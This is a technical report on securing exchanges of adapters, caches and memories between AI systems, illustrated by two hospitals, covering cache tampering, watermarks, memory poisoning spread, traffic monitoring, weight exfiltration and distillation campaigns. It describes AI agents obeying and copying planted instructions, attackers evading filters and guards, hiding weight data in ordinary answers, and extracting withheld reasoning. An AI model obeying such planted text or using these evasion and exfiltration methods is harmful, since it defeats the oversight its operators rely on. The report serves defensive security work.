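However, an attacker who knew about the filter could keep the numbers at a normal size. The filter then caught none of the 65 corrupted caches, and the score fell to 0.077. A trained detector also failed against an attacker who had planned for it: the team scored 0.092, worse than the 0.108 it got by discarding a specialist at random. These attacks required the coordinator's weights, but anyone can download those if the hospitals use an open model.

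### Authenticating a cache

Brito and Baquero had more success with a message authentication code (MAC). The sender makes a manifest that names the specialist, session and model and includes hashes of the written statement and the cache. The sender then computes the MAC over the manifest with a secret key.

The check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. This test used stored descriptions of earlier caches, not their full contents, but in separate tests the check also caught a change to a single number. When a cache failed, the coordinator could ignore it and use the others, which brought the score back to 0.338.

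But a dishonest specialist has a valid key and can sign a harmful cache, which the MAC would then accept. This limit is serious because the attacks that ruined the team's results all modelled a compromised specialist.

Signatures on stored files have the same limit, but Alder can test an adapter for weeks before using it, whereas it uses a cache within seconds. Attesting Birch's machine would make it harder for an intruder to replace the software that produces the caches. Alder could also ask for the source text and rebuild a random sample of caches with its own copy of the model. Rebuilding every cache would remove the time saved by sharing them, and the method would not work for any part of a cache that Birch's model produced without writing text.

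### Watermarks inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the check into the numbers themselves. The sender adds a small amount α to some numbers in the cache and subtracts it from others, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. If *V* is an original number and σ is its secret sign, +1 or −1, the marked number is *V* + ασ. The checker multiplies it by the same sign:

(*V* + ασ)σ = *V*σ + α

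Over many numbers, *V*σ averages to roughly zero because the signs are random, which leaves α. Someone without the key doesn't know the signs, so the mark is hard for them to find or copy.

In 1,500 transfers between four cooperating agents, the marked caches scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. The pass mark was 0.01. The watermark did not noticeably reduce accuracy on school mathematics problems. But the scores for altered caches reveal a problem:

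| Change to the marked cache | Watermark score | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Targeted tampering | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Heavy random noise | 0.036 | 1.0% |

Every altered cache in the table scores above the pass mark of 0.01, so it would be accepted. Beheshti and Xu count the tampering as detected, but the high scores show only that the watermark survived it. Raising the pass mark would not solve this, because the targeted tampering scored higher than harmless compression. A MAC is better for detecting changes in transit, since any change makes it fail.

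KVMARK is more useful for checking a chain of agents. Each agent adds to the cache it receives, so the first agent's watermark should still be in the final cache. When the second agent replaced its input with its own content, the first agent's watermark turned up in only 3 of 500 final caches. A MAC on each transfer would miss this substitution because the second agent can compute a valid MAC for the content it substituted.

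The method does not detect a compromised agent that keeps its input and adds harmful content. It also requires all the agents to have the same architecture and one operator to hold the master key, so two hospitals would have to agree on who that operator should be.

### Translating caches between models

A cache normally works only with the model that made it, but a small trained program called a mapper can translate it into a form another model can use. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the receiving model still refuses harmful requests after such a translation. The tests covered 24 combinations of model pairs from three families, four types of mapper and two sets of training text for the mappers.

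Without an attacker, harmful answers became significantly more common in 13 of the 24, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, the receiving model gave significantly more harmful answers than the sending model did on its own, so the sender's weaker safety training cannot be the whole explanation. But four of the eight mappers for Meta's Llama models made the receiver refuse significantly more often, although only two of these improvements persisted when the researchers let the model vary its answers.

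A model decides whether to refuse a request partly from its internal representation of that request. After a transfer, the receiving model uses a representation that another model formed and a mapper altered. The mapper was trained to preserve accuracy, which does not guarantee that it preserves refusals.

The same problem weakens defences against instructions hidden in documents. One model, trained to ignore such instructions, followed 0.4% of them when it read the documents itself. When a smaller model read them and sent it a translated cache, it followed between 26.2% and 29.7% with the four default mappers. It followed 31.9% when the documents were read by an undefended model that needed no mapper, so translation was not the only cause. Alder would therefore need to know how well Birch's model resists hidden instructions, even if its own resists them well.

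Baser and colleagues also built a guard that corrects the translated cache on the receiver's side. When the sender's safety training had been removed, the recommended version brought the rate of harmful answers to within 4.5 points of the receiver's normal rate. Even against a stricter version, an attacker who knew the guard's weights and retrained the sender to get past it got harmful answers to 73.3–87.5% of requests. The guard therefore has to be used alongside sender authentication, and its weights have to stay secret.

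### Memories that agents copy

A person can read a written memory, but agents also reword memories, keep them for months and pass them on. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined Hermes, an agent framework that updates its own memory and skills. All 40 harmful payloads that the researchers introduced through these updates persisted, and starting a new conversation does not remove them.

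*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes how a bad memory can reach other agents. One agent saves it privately, the system later moves it to the team's shared memory, and a second agent uses it without having seen the original source. Before showing an entry to another agent, the proposed defence checks that the entry is still active and that the agent is within the entry's permitted scope. For example, a note about one clinic's drug stocks should not reach an agent that orders for another clinic.

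Copying a memory can also remove its restrictions. "A doctor approved this dose for one patient" might become "this dose is approved" after a few rewordings. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording the sender, receiver, copied content and any restrictions for each copy.

Text filters are more useful for memories than for caches, but they can miss a harmful memory that looks clean. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that memories derived from toxic text influenced later agents even after a classifier had rated the memories acceptable.

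### How the network affects spread

Suppose an agent accepts a bad memory from a contact 30% of the time. In a chain of four agents, the memory must be accepted three times to get from the first agent to the last, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the agents all read from one central store, a bad memory in the store is only one transfer away from each of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that shared memories spread poison more readily than separate ones.

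Chains can be less safe than other network shapes because each agent hears from only one other agent and has no other sources to dilute a bad one. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* found that toxic influence spread through every network shape tested, but that chains concentrated it and heavily branching networks diluted it.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new copies that each copy produces:

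R = number of contacts × chance that each accepts

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) note that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing it on. If *p* is 30%, the threshold is about 3.3 contacts. With four contacts, each system passes the idea to an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 others, so each generation of copies is 20% larger than the last. If a bad memory spread this way from one system, an average of about 32 systems would have it after ten generations.

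If screening stops half of the transfers that would have succeeded, R falls to 0.6. The outbreak then shrinks, and its average total size is:

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 systems

Imperfect screening can stop the growth. In this example, blocking more than a sixth of the transfers brings R below 1.

Actual spread can vary widely around the average, though. If each contact accepts or refuses independently, about 60% of outbreaks that start from one system would die out by chance, even when R is 1.2. A shared store with 40 readers would produce 12 new copies on average, and screening out half of them would still leave six. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest checks on the sources that the most systems read.

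Real networks also run out of new contacts, and a possible contact may never pass anything on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment.

### Simulated and observed spread

Most of the evidence on large outbreaks comes from simulations. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), AI assistants had separate memories and never contacted one another, but their users exchanged ordinary documents. An assistant that read a poisoned document could remember its instructions and copy them into documents it wrote later. In networks of 30 assistants, the early reproduction number was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model, and the attack reached 60–100% of the assistants.

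Just over half of the affected assistants (53%) did not pass the instructions on, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. One document was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read another poisoned document and be affected again.

The simulated attack depended on assistants sending their documents to an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing connections would block that route. A classifier that looked for instructions from anyone other than the user flagged all the poisoned memories from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

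Papadopoulos and colleagues found less cause for alarm in their own simulations and call the risk "real but currently limited". Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and the most capable models tended to be harder to influence, with some exceptions. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. Ideas often changed as agents reworded them, and some kept spreading after they had lost their original message. A search for the hash of the first version would miss the reworded versions.

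There is much less evidence from real use. For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) spent a month observing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and similar sites. Agents posted skills, memory designs and security advice. Within 24 hours of one agent's warning about a flaw in a shared skill, another had built a tool to check for it. This shows that agents exchange lessons outside the laboratory, but the study did not measure how many agents adopted them. A single researcher classified the material, and people may have written some of the posts.

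Attempts to spread harmful instructions have also appeared in real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts in 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. OpenAI reported that self-copying instructions emerged while it was training its models against attacks, but it saw no effects outside simulated tools.

None of this gives a reproduction number for a network in everyday use. A hospital could estimate the number for its own network by planting a harmless marked note and counting how many agents repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) similarly used a neutral codeword to track spread through teams of agents.

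## Monitoring transfer traffic

The checks on signatures, code and weights apply only to packets that Alder knows it has received. A monitor watches transfer traffic, meaning the network connections that carry packets and the records of those connections. It can also reveal a packet that nobody at the hospital requested, or one that is leaving without permission.

### Where a monitor can stand

Suppose Birch sends its 34 MB adapter to Alder over an encrypted connection. A monitor on the network between the two hospitals can record that about 34 MB went from Birch to Alder at 14:05, but it cannot distinguish version 3 of the adapter from version 2, or from compressed patient notes of the same size. To distinguish them, the monitor has to be at a point where the data is unencrypted.

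| Position | What a monitor there can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's exit, before encryption | The files and who requested them | Files that leave by another route, such as a laptop or USB drive |
| A gateway that decrypts traffic | The files, in both directions | Anything the two systems encrypted separately beforehand |
| A gateway that does not decrypt | The parties, time and size of each transfer | The content |
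| The registry | Lookups, and downloads if it also stores packets | Transfers directly between two hospitals |
| Alder's entrance, after decryption | The files and their signatures | What Birch sends to anyone else |

The registry has little information about any one transfer, but it covers many organisations. Its operator could notice that 50 newly registered systems had all looked up the same adapter within an hour, which neither hospital could learn from its own traffic.

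A monitor cannot check traffic that bypasses it. A doctor at Alder's hospital might install an AI agent on a laptop and have it download skills from a public site. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why a network monitor often misses such agents. The monitor can record an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites. A model that runs on the laptop may produce no outside traffic.

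Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that runs on each Windows computer. They compared it with two simple rules based only on behaviour, such as whether a program connected to a remote service and ran commands. Ordinary software tools do the same, and both rules flagged every harmless program that behaved like an agent. The new detector also identifies the service at the other end of the connection. It flagged none of these harmless programs and found every test agent in most runs. The test was small (12 artificial agents on one computer), and about one scan in three detected an agent that connected only occasionally.

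### What a log should record

A log of transfers lets a hospital reconstruct what happened after something has gone wrong. An entry for Birch's adapter would need at least the following:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | Put transfers in order and expose gaps |
| Sender, receiver and signing key | Find everything a stolen key signed |
| Packet hash and size | Identify the exact version |
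| Session reference | Connect the transfer to the terms the hospitals agreed |
| Decision, and who or what made it | Show why Alder accepted, held or rejected the packet |

Sharif proposes a similar record for every answer a model gives. The record includes hashes of the request, the answer and the model's weights, and a single-use random number. To prevent replay, the recipient checks that the record's time is recent, with a suggested limit of five minutes, and that the random number has not been used before.

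An intruder who reaches the log may try to delete the evidence. A hash chain, like the one in lifecycle attestation, makes this noticeable:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entry *n*)

Editing one entry breaks the chain, but an intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all the later hashes, or cut off the last 20 entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Alder can guard against both by giving Birch its latest hash after each transfer. The intruder could then change only the entries Alder had logged since it last sent a hash without contradicting Birch's copy.

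The chain can't show that an entry was true when Alder wrote it, or that Alder logged every transfer. Comparing the two hospitals' logs helps, because each transfer should appear in both.

### Matching what arrives

The simplest rule for incoming packets is to accept only what Alder expects. When a file arrives, the monitor computes its hash and looks for a registered packet with the same hash. It then checks that the sender and time fit a session Alder agreed to. If anything doesn't match, the file goes into separate storage that no model can read.

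The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), similarly requires developers of the most advanced models to hold all outside data in a staging area until software and a person have screened it for attacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

Most files that Alder holds back will probably be harmless. For instance, Birch might publish version 4 before anyone at Alder's hospital has approved its hash. The rule also works better for model weights than for memories or skills. Few people at a hospital have reason to receive a file of model weights, so an unexpected one stands out. But a harmful memory or skill can be a page of text inside an ordinary email, and a hospital can't hold every email until someone has registered it.

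Once Alder loads the adapter, the monitor can compare the model's behaviour with a baseline from before the import. Suppose the model reported a drug allergy in 300 of 1,000 notes the month before and 240 of 1,000 the month after. If the patients were similar, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so someone should investigate. The comparison would still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. The baseline should also cover the agent's network connections and file access, since a new connection to an unknown website is easier to spot than a slightly worse answer.

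### Limits on outbound volume

Outgoing traffic needs different rules, because a thief will not register a stolen packet. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 MB per second, the time to copy out a packet depends on its size:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's adapter | 34 MB | 34 seconds |
| The caches for one question in Brito and Baquero's test | 279 MB | Just under 5 minutes |
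| A model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | About 4.4 hours |
| The largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues signed | 2,276 GB | About 26 days |

A volume limit therefore protects large models but gives adapters almost no protection. Even a 4.4-hour theft would finish before anyone noticed if it began at midnight and nobody looked at the alarms until morning. A thief could also quantise the model from 16 bits per weight to 4 first, which would cut the time to about 67 minutes with some loss of quality.

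A stricter limit would also restrict the model's ordinary work. The hospital would have to limit all outgoing data to about 500 bytes per second, or roughly 85 English words, to make stealing the 16 GB model take a year. That might be enough for a few users at once. For the 2,276 GB model, the same one-year delay would allow about 72,000 bytes per second, or 12,000 words.

Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services, relies on this difference in size. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", where hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit works even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices the theft. Developers can stay within it by sending out less, for example by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their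 draft that the method fails if the model is not much larger than the output it has to send.

The limit also restricts legitimate exchange. Under SL5, anything too large for the network limit must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which the draft says may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the document is a voluntary first draft from a non-profit group, and their involvement does not mean that either company has adopted the rules.

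### Weight data hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who can't send a model's weights as a file might hide them in the model's answers. When the model has two equally suitable next words, choosing the first could stand for 0 and the second for 1. The answer would still read normally, and an accomplice who knew the encoding could recover the bits.

At one bit per word, the 16 GB model would take 128 billion words to send. A service that wrote 100 million words a day would need about three and a half years to send it and less than three days to send the 34 MB adapter.

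Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring for hidden data among the additional protections but do not specify a method. One method being researched is to repeat the model's calculation. Models normally use random numbers to choose between likely words. If the operator fixes those numbers in advance, a second machine with the same weights can process the same prompt and should get the same answer. An answer that contains hidden data would differ from the second machine's in many places.

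Small rounding differences between processors can also change a word occasionally, so the checker has to tolerate a few mismatches. An intruder could hide data within that tolerance, though much more slowly. The checking machine also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives a thief a second place to steal them from.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Another model can learn from an answer even if nothing is hidden in it. In unauthorised distillation, a company collects answers from a competitor's model and trains its own model on them, against the competitor's terms of service. The competitor can't stop answering its customers, so it has to work out which of them are collecting training data.

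Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a limit on each account would probably have missed much of the activity.

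The campaigns stood out when Anthropic compared accounts. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their requests in a synchronised pattern.

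Identifying the company responsible required other evidence, including network addresses and request metadata (the technical details sent with each request). Anthropic reported that the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

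A campaign that spreads its accounts over several providers can look small to each of them. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and some of those companies have observed the same actors on their platforms. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked possible improvements to AI security. They placed sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

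### What has followed

In April the US government promised to share information, help develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) called these proposals underwhelming and doubted they would have much effect. Two months later, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many ordinary users would exceed.

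Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) named seven companies and gave totals for five. The daily averages below follow from its figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
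| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Some of the increase since February may come from better detection, but the disclosures and account bans did not end the practice. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

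The other two cases, SenseTime and MiniMax, show how distillation can bypass a monitor. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so that it could collect the exchanges. The requests in such transcripts come from real users with ordinary purposes, so a monitor has no unusual pattern of prompts to detect.

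Several campaigns sought the model's reasoning, which is more useful for training than a final answer. Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning and withholds the text. Anthropic reported that Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes a similar effort that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

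The developers have taken other measures besides bans. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. Claude summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful, and new accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal more. The owners of some suspicious accounts must verify their identity. Uren reports that grey-market sellers already supply false identity documents and recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person.

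### Replies from the accused and doubts about attribution

The accused companies have said little in public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of industrial-scale model stealing* noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement on the February claims. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said the claims were meant to hold back Chinese AI and that distillation is common throughout the industry.

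After US officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no evidence of its own.

The traffic patterns are good evidence that someone was collecting training data on a large scale. Identifying who did it is harder, because outsiders can't examine the logs behind the accusations. Proxy services pass on requests and hide where they came from, and Uren says they serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts in a pool that Alibaba used, so a count for one company could include another's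 traffic. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

A joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supports the general accusation and names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. However, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This can't be right as written, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 dates from early 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates or the list, but it is a reason to treat the advisory's details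 with caution.

### False alarms

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with the throughput of a large enterprise. A hospital that opened an account to process ten years of clinical notes could match both. As with scans for backdoors, most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare.

The response to an alarm matters as much as how often the alarm goes off. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. A wrongly suspected hospital would then receive worse answers without knowing it. Blocking the account or asking for proof of identity would be safer for medical uses, because the hospital would at least know that something was wrong and could appeal. Canale and Soulis's detector responds even more mildly to an unapproved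 agent, showing the user a notice and leaving the agent running.

### Trade secrets and personal data

A monitor that reads content can expose the information it is supposed to protect. A gateway that decrypts Birch's traffic can copy the adapter, so a hospital that hires an outside company to run the gateway has to trust that company with the adapter.

The distillation investigations show how much a monitor can uncover. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot sent almost 300,000 in ten days. Anthropic's investigators found working passwords for a Russian government database and the specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. Conversations that Xiaomi replayed through Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. The Chinese companies caused the original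 exposure, but Anthropic's staff also learned what was in the messages by investigating. The users had probably never agreed to either.

A hospital can reduce the exposure by logging hashes and sizes instead of content. This works well for an adapter, but a hash gives short text little protection. If a log holds the hash of "allergy: penicillin", anyone can hash a list of common drug allergies and find the match. A keyed message authentication code prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

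Size and timing also reveal information. If the only registered adapter of 41.3 MB is for a rare disease, an observer who records a hospital downloading 41.3 MB can guess what the hospital is treating. Padding all adapters to 64 MB would hide the difference from the observer, but also from any monitor that relies on size. Secure aggregation has a similar trade-off because hiding each hospital's update also hides a malicious one.

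### Monitors as targets

An intruder who takes over a decrypting gateway may get its keys, every packet that passes through and the suspicious files in storage. The log would also show which hospitals exchange what, and when. Monitors also have to open untrusted files, so a malicious packet could attack them, as happened to Hugging Face's systems in July.

The hospital can limit the damage by splitting the work among machines. One machine can compare hashes and hold unmatched files without opening them, while another with no outside connection does the deeper scans. Neither needs permission to change Alder's model or release a held packet. The hospital can also deny the machine that writes the log permission to delete from it, and can erase stored content after a few weeks but keep the hashes for longer.

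## Standards, legal duties and the recall of a bad packet

If Birch's hospital finds a fault in its adapter, it can delete the file from its own server and warn Alder's hospital, but it cannot remove the copy Alder has already loaded. Whether Alder's hospital has to act on the warning depends on what the two hospitals agreed and on the law where they operate.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts such situations into three tiers by how much common governance the interacting agents have. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote the study at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

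### Who can require each safeguard

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they write together or a platform operator sets for them. In an open environment, no authority covers both sides. Reid and colleagues write about agents in general, but their tiers carry over to packets fairly directly:

| | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
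|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The organisation | The members, or a platform operator | Each organisation, for its own systems only |
| Registration | The organisation can require it for every agent and packet | The agreement can make it a condition of joining | A registry can require it for a listing, but nobody has to seek one |
| Handshake | The organisation can require it for every transfer | The shared platform can refuse connections without it | A receiver can refuse senders that do not authenticate |
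| Packet checks | The organisation can require them before any model loads a packet | The agreement can require signatures and joint tests | A receiver can check what it takes in, and a registry can insist on signed releases |
| Monitoring | The organisation can log all transfers | The agreement can require members to share logs and report incidents | Each organisation can watch its own traffic and share warnings if it chooses |

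An organisation can leave the first tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes tier once a customer or supplier connects an agent. A hospital group also leaves the first tier, at least for that packet, when one of its agents downloads a skill from a public site.

Ten hospitals that train a model together would form a federation. Their agreement could require members to register and sign every adapter and to report faults within a day. The server that passes adapters between them could enforce the signing requirement by refusing unsigned files. It could not check whether a member had tested its adapter properly, so the hospitals would also need joint tests and a way to settle disputes.

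After an incident, the members have to combine their separate logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, a tamper-evident log and a signed record from each member of what its own agents did. Competitors can cooperate on such terms. Swift, the payment-messaging network, ran a trial in 2025 in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data.

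In an open environment, an organisation can confine its agent to a few narrow tasks, or it can deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs public infrastructure that is still immature. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free certificates. Agents have no equivalent issuer that most organisations trust, and nobody has both the standing and the funding to set one up.

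### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Australia

US agencies have mostly issued voluntary guidance on agent security. NIST's AI centre began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, covering security, identity and interoperability. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence regulators and large buyers. A hospital might therefore first encounter a NIST recommendation, such as one of its October principles on agent identity, as a clause in a purchasing contract.

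The rules for handling AI incidents are less settled. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, discusses possible changes to the institute's main guide to incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same workshop, distinguishes the continuous sharing of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which means formal notice to a designated authority. A recall may need both, since a report to a regulator does not by itself warn the other hospitals.

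By October, the AI centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It worked with the NSA and CISA to issue ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. The practices include telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

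However, a footnote classifies the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so a planted backdoor does not count as the primary cause of such an incident. A hospital that imported a backdoored adapter would have to rely mainly on ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

Australia also relies on guidance here. In a summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for the safety of single agents. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, co-wrote that guidance. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that no organisation can close alone but make no policy recommendations. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry body, has published a framework for AI incident response that covers the separate responsibilities of providers and consumers.

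### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but many of its duties do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, started to apply on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

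The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. Software that picks out diagnoses from doctors' notes is a less obvious case. Its risk status and compliance date would probably depend on whether it counts as a medical device.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and protect their systems against attack. Article 15 of the Act mentions poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. It does not require a particular handshake or signature, so providers can choose their own measures.

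Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one, on quality management, by October 2026. The law presumes that a provider who follows such a standard has met the corresponding duty. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and following its voluntary Code of Practice for those models does not create this presumption.

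| Standing in December 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Binding now | AI Act duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| Binding later | AI Act duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Voluntary | The October practices from US agencies, Australian guidance, the EU Code of Practice, OpenSSF Model Signing |
| Unfinished | Most of the EU's technical standards, NIST's possible changes to its incident guide, the IETF drafts on handshakes |

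A packet that crosses borders may come under several sets of rules. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue that EU, US and Chinese requirements for the identities of AI systems conflict in ways that companies can manage but not resolve. China already has a filing system for algorithms, and its amended Cybersecurity Law, which includes AI provisions and applies more broadly to activity abroad, took effect in January 2026.

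### Liability between sender and receiver

Alder's model may contain work by the developer of the base model, Birch's hospital and Alder's own hospital. When an organisation builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model, the AI Act makes the builder responsible for the system's final compliance. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through such a case with a bank and argue that the builder may be unable to prove compliance because the model's developer holds the technical information needed to do so.

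Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation also takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies or repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use. Alder's hospital could do this by turning a general writing assistant into a tool for choosing treatments.

A different test applies to changes in a general-purpose model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the changed model only if the modification is significant. Small changes can still be dangerous. In one experiment Gomes cites, ten training examples costing under $0.20 undid a model's safety training. Birch's adapter could also change the base model's behaviour a great deal without giving Birch's hospital a model provider's duties.

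Article 25 of the Act partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the supplier of any component what information and help the supplier will give. The article exempts suppliers that offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If Birch's hospital shared its adapter that way, the Act would not require it to sign such an agreement with Alder's hospital.

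Injured patients have a separate route to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Gomes reads it as making those who deploy modified models liable for the harm they cause. The directive does not compensate a hospital for retraining its model, so the hospitals have to settle in their contract who pays for that.

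The contract should also set a deadline for reporting faults. If Birch's signed warning reaches Alder's hospital on Monday but Alder keeps using the adapter until Friday, Birch's hospital could reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for harm after Monday. Both hospitals would need their logs to settle the dispute.

### Recalling an adapter from forty organisations

Suppose forty organisations have imported version 3 of Birch's adapter when Birch's hospital discovers that the adapter leaves drug allergies out of some notes. Twenty-eight of them keep the adapter as a separate file, and twelve have merged it into their own models.

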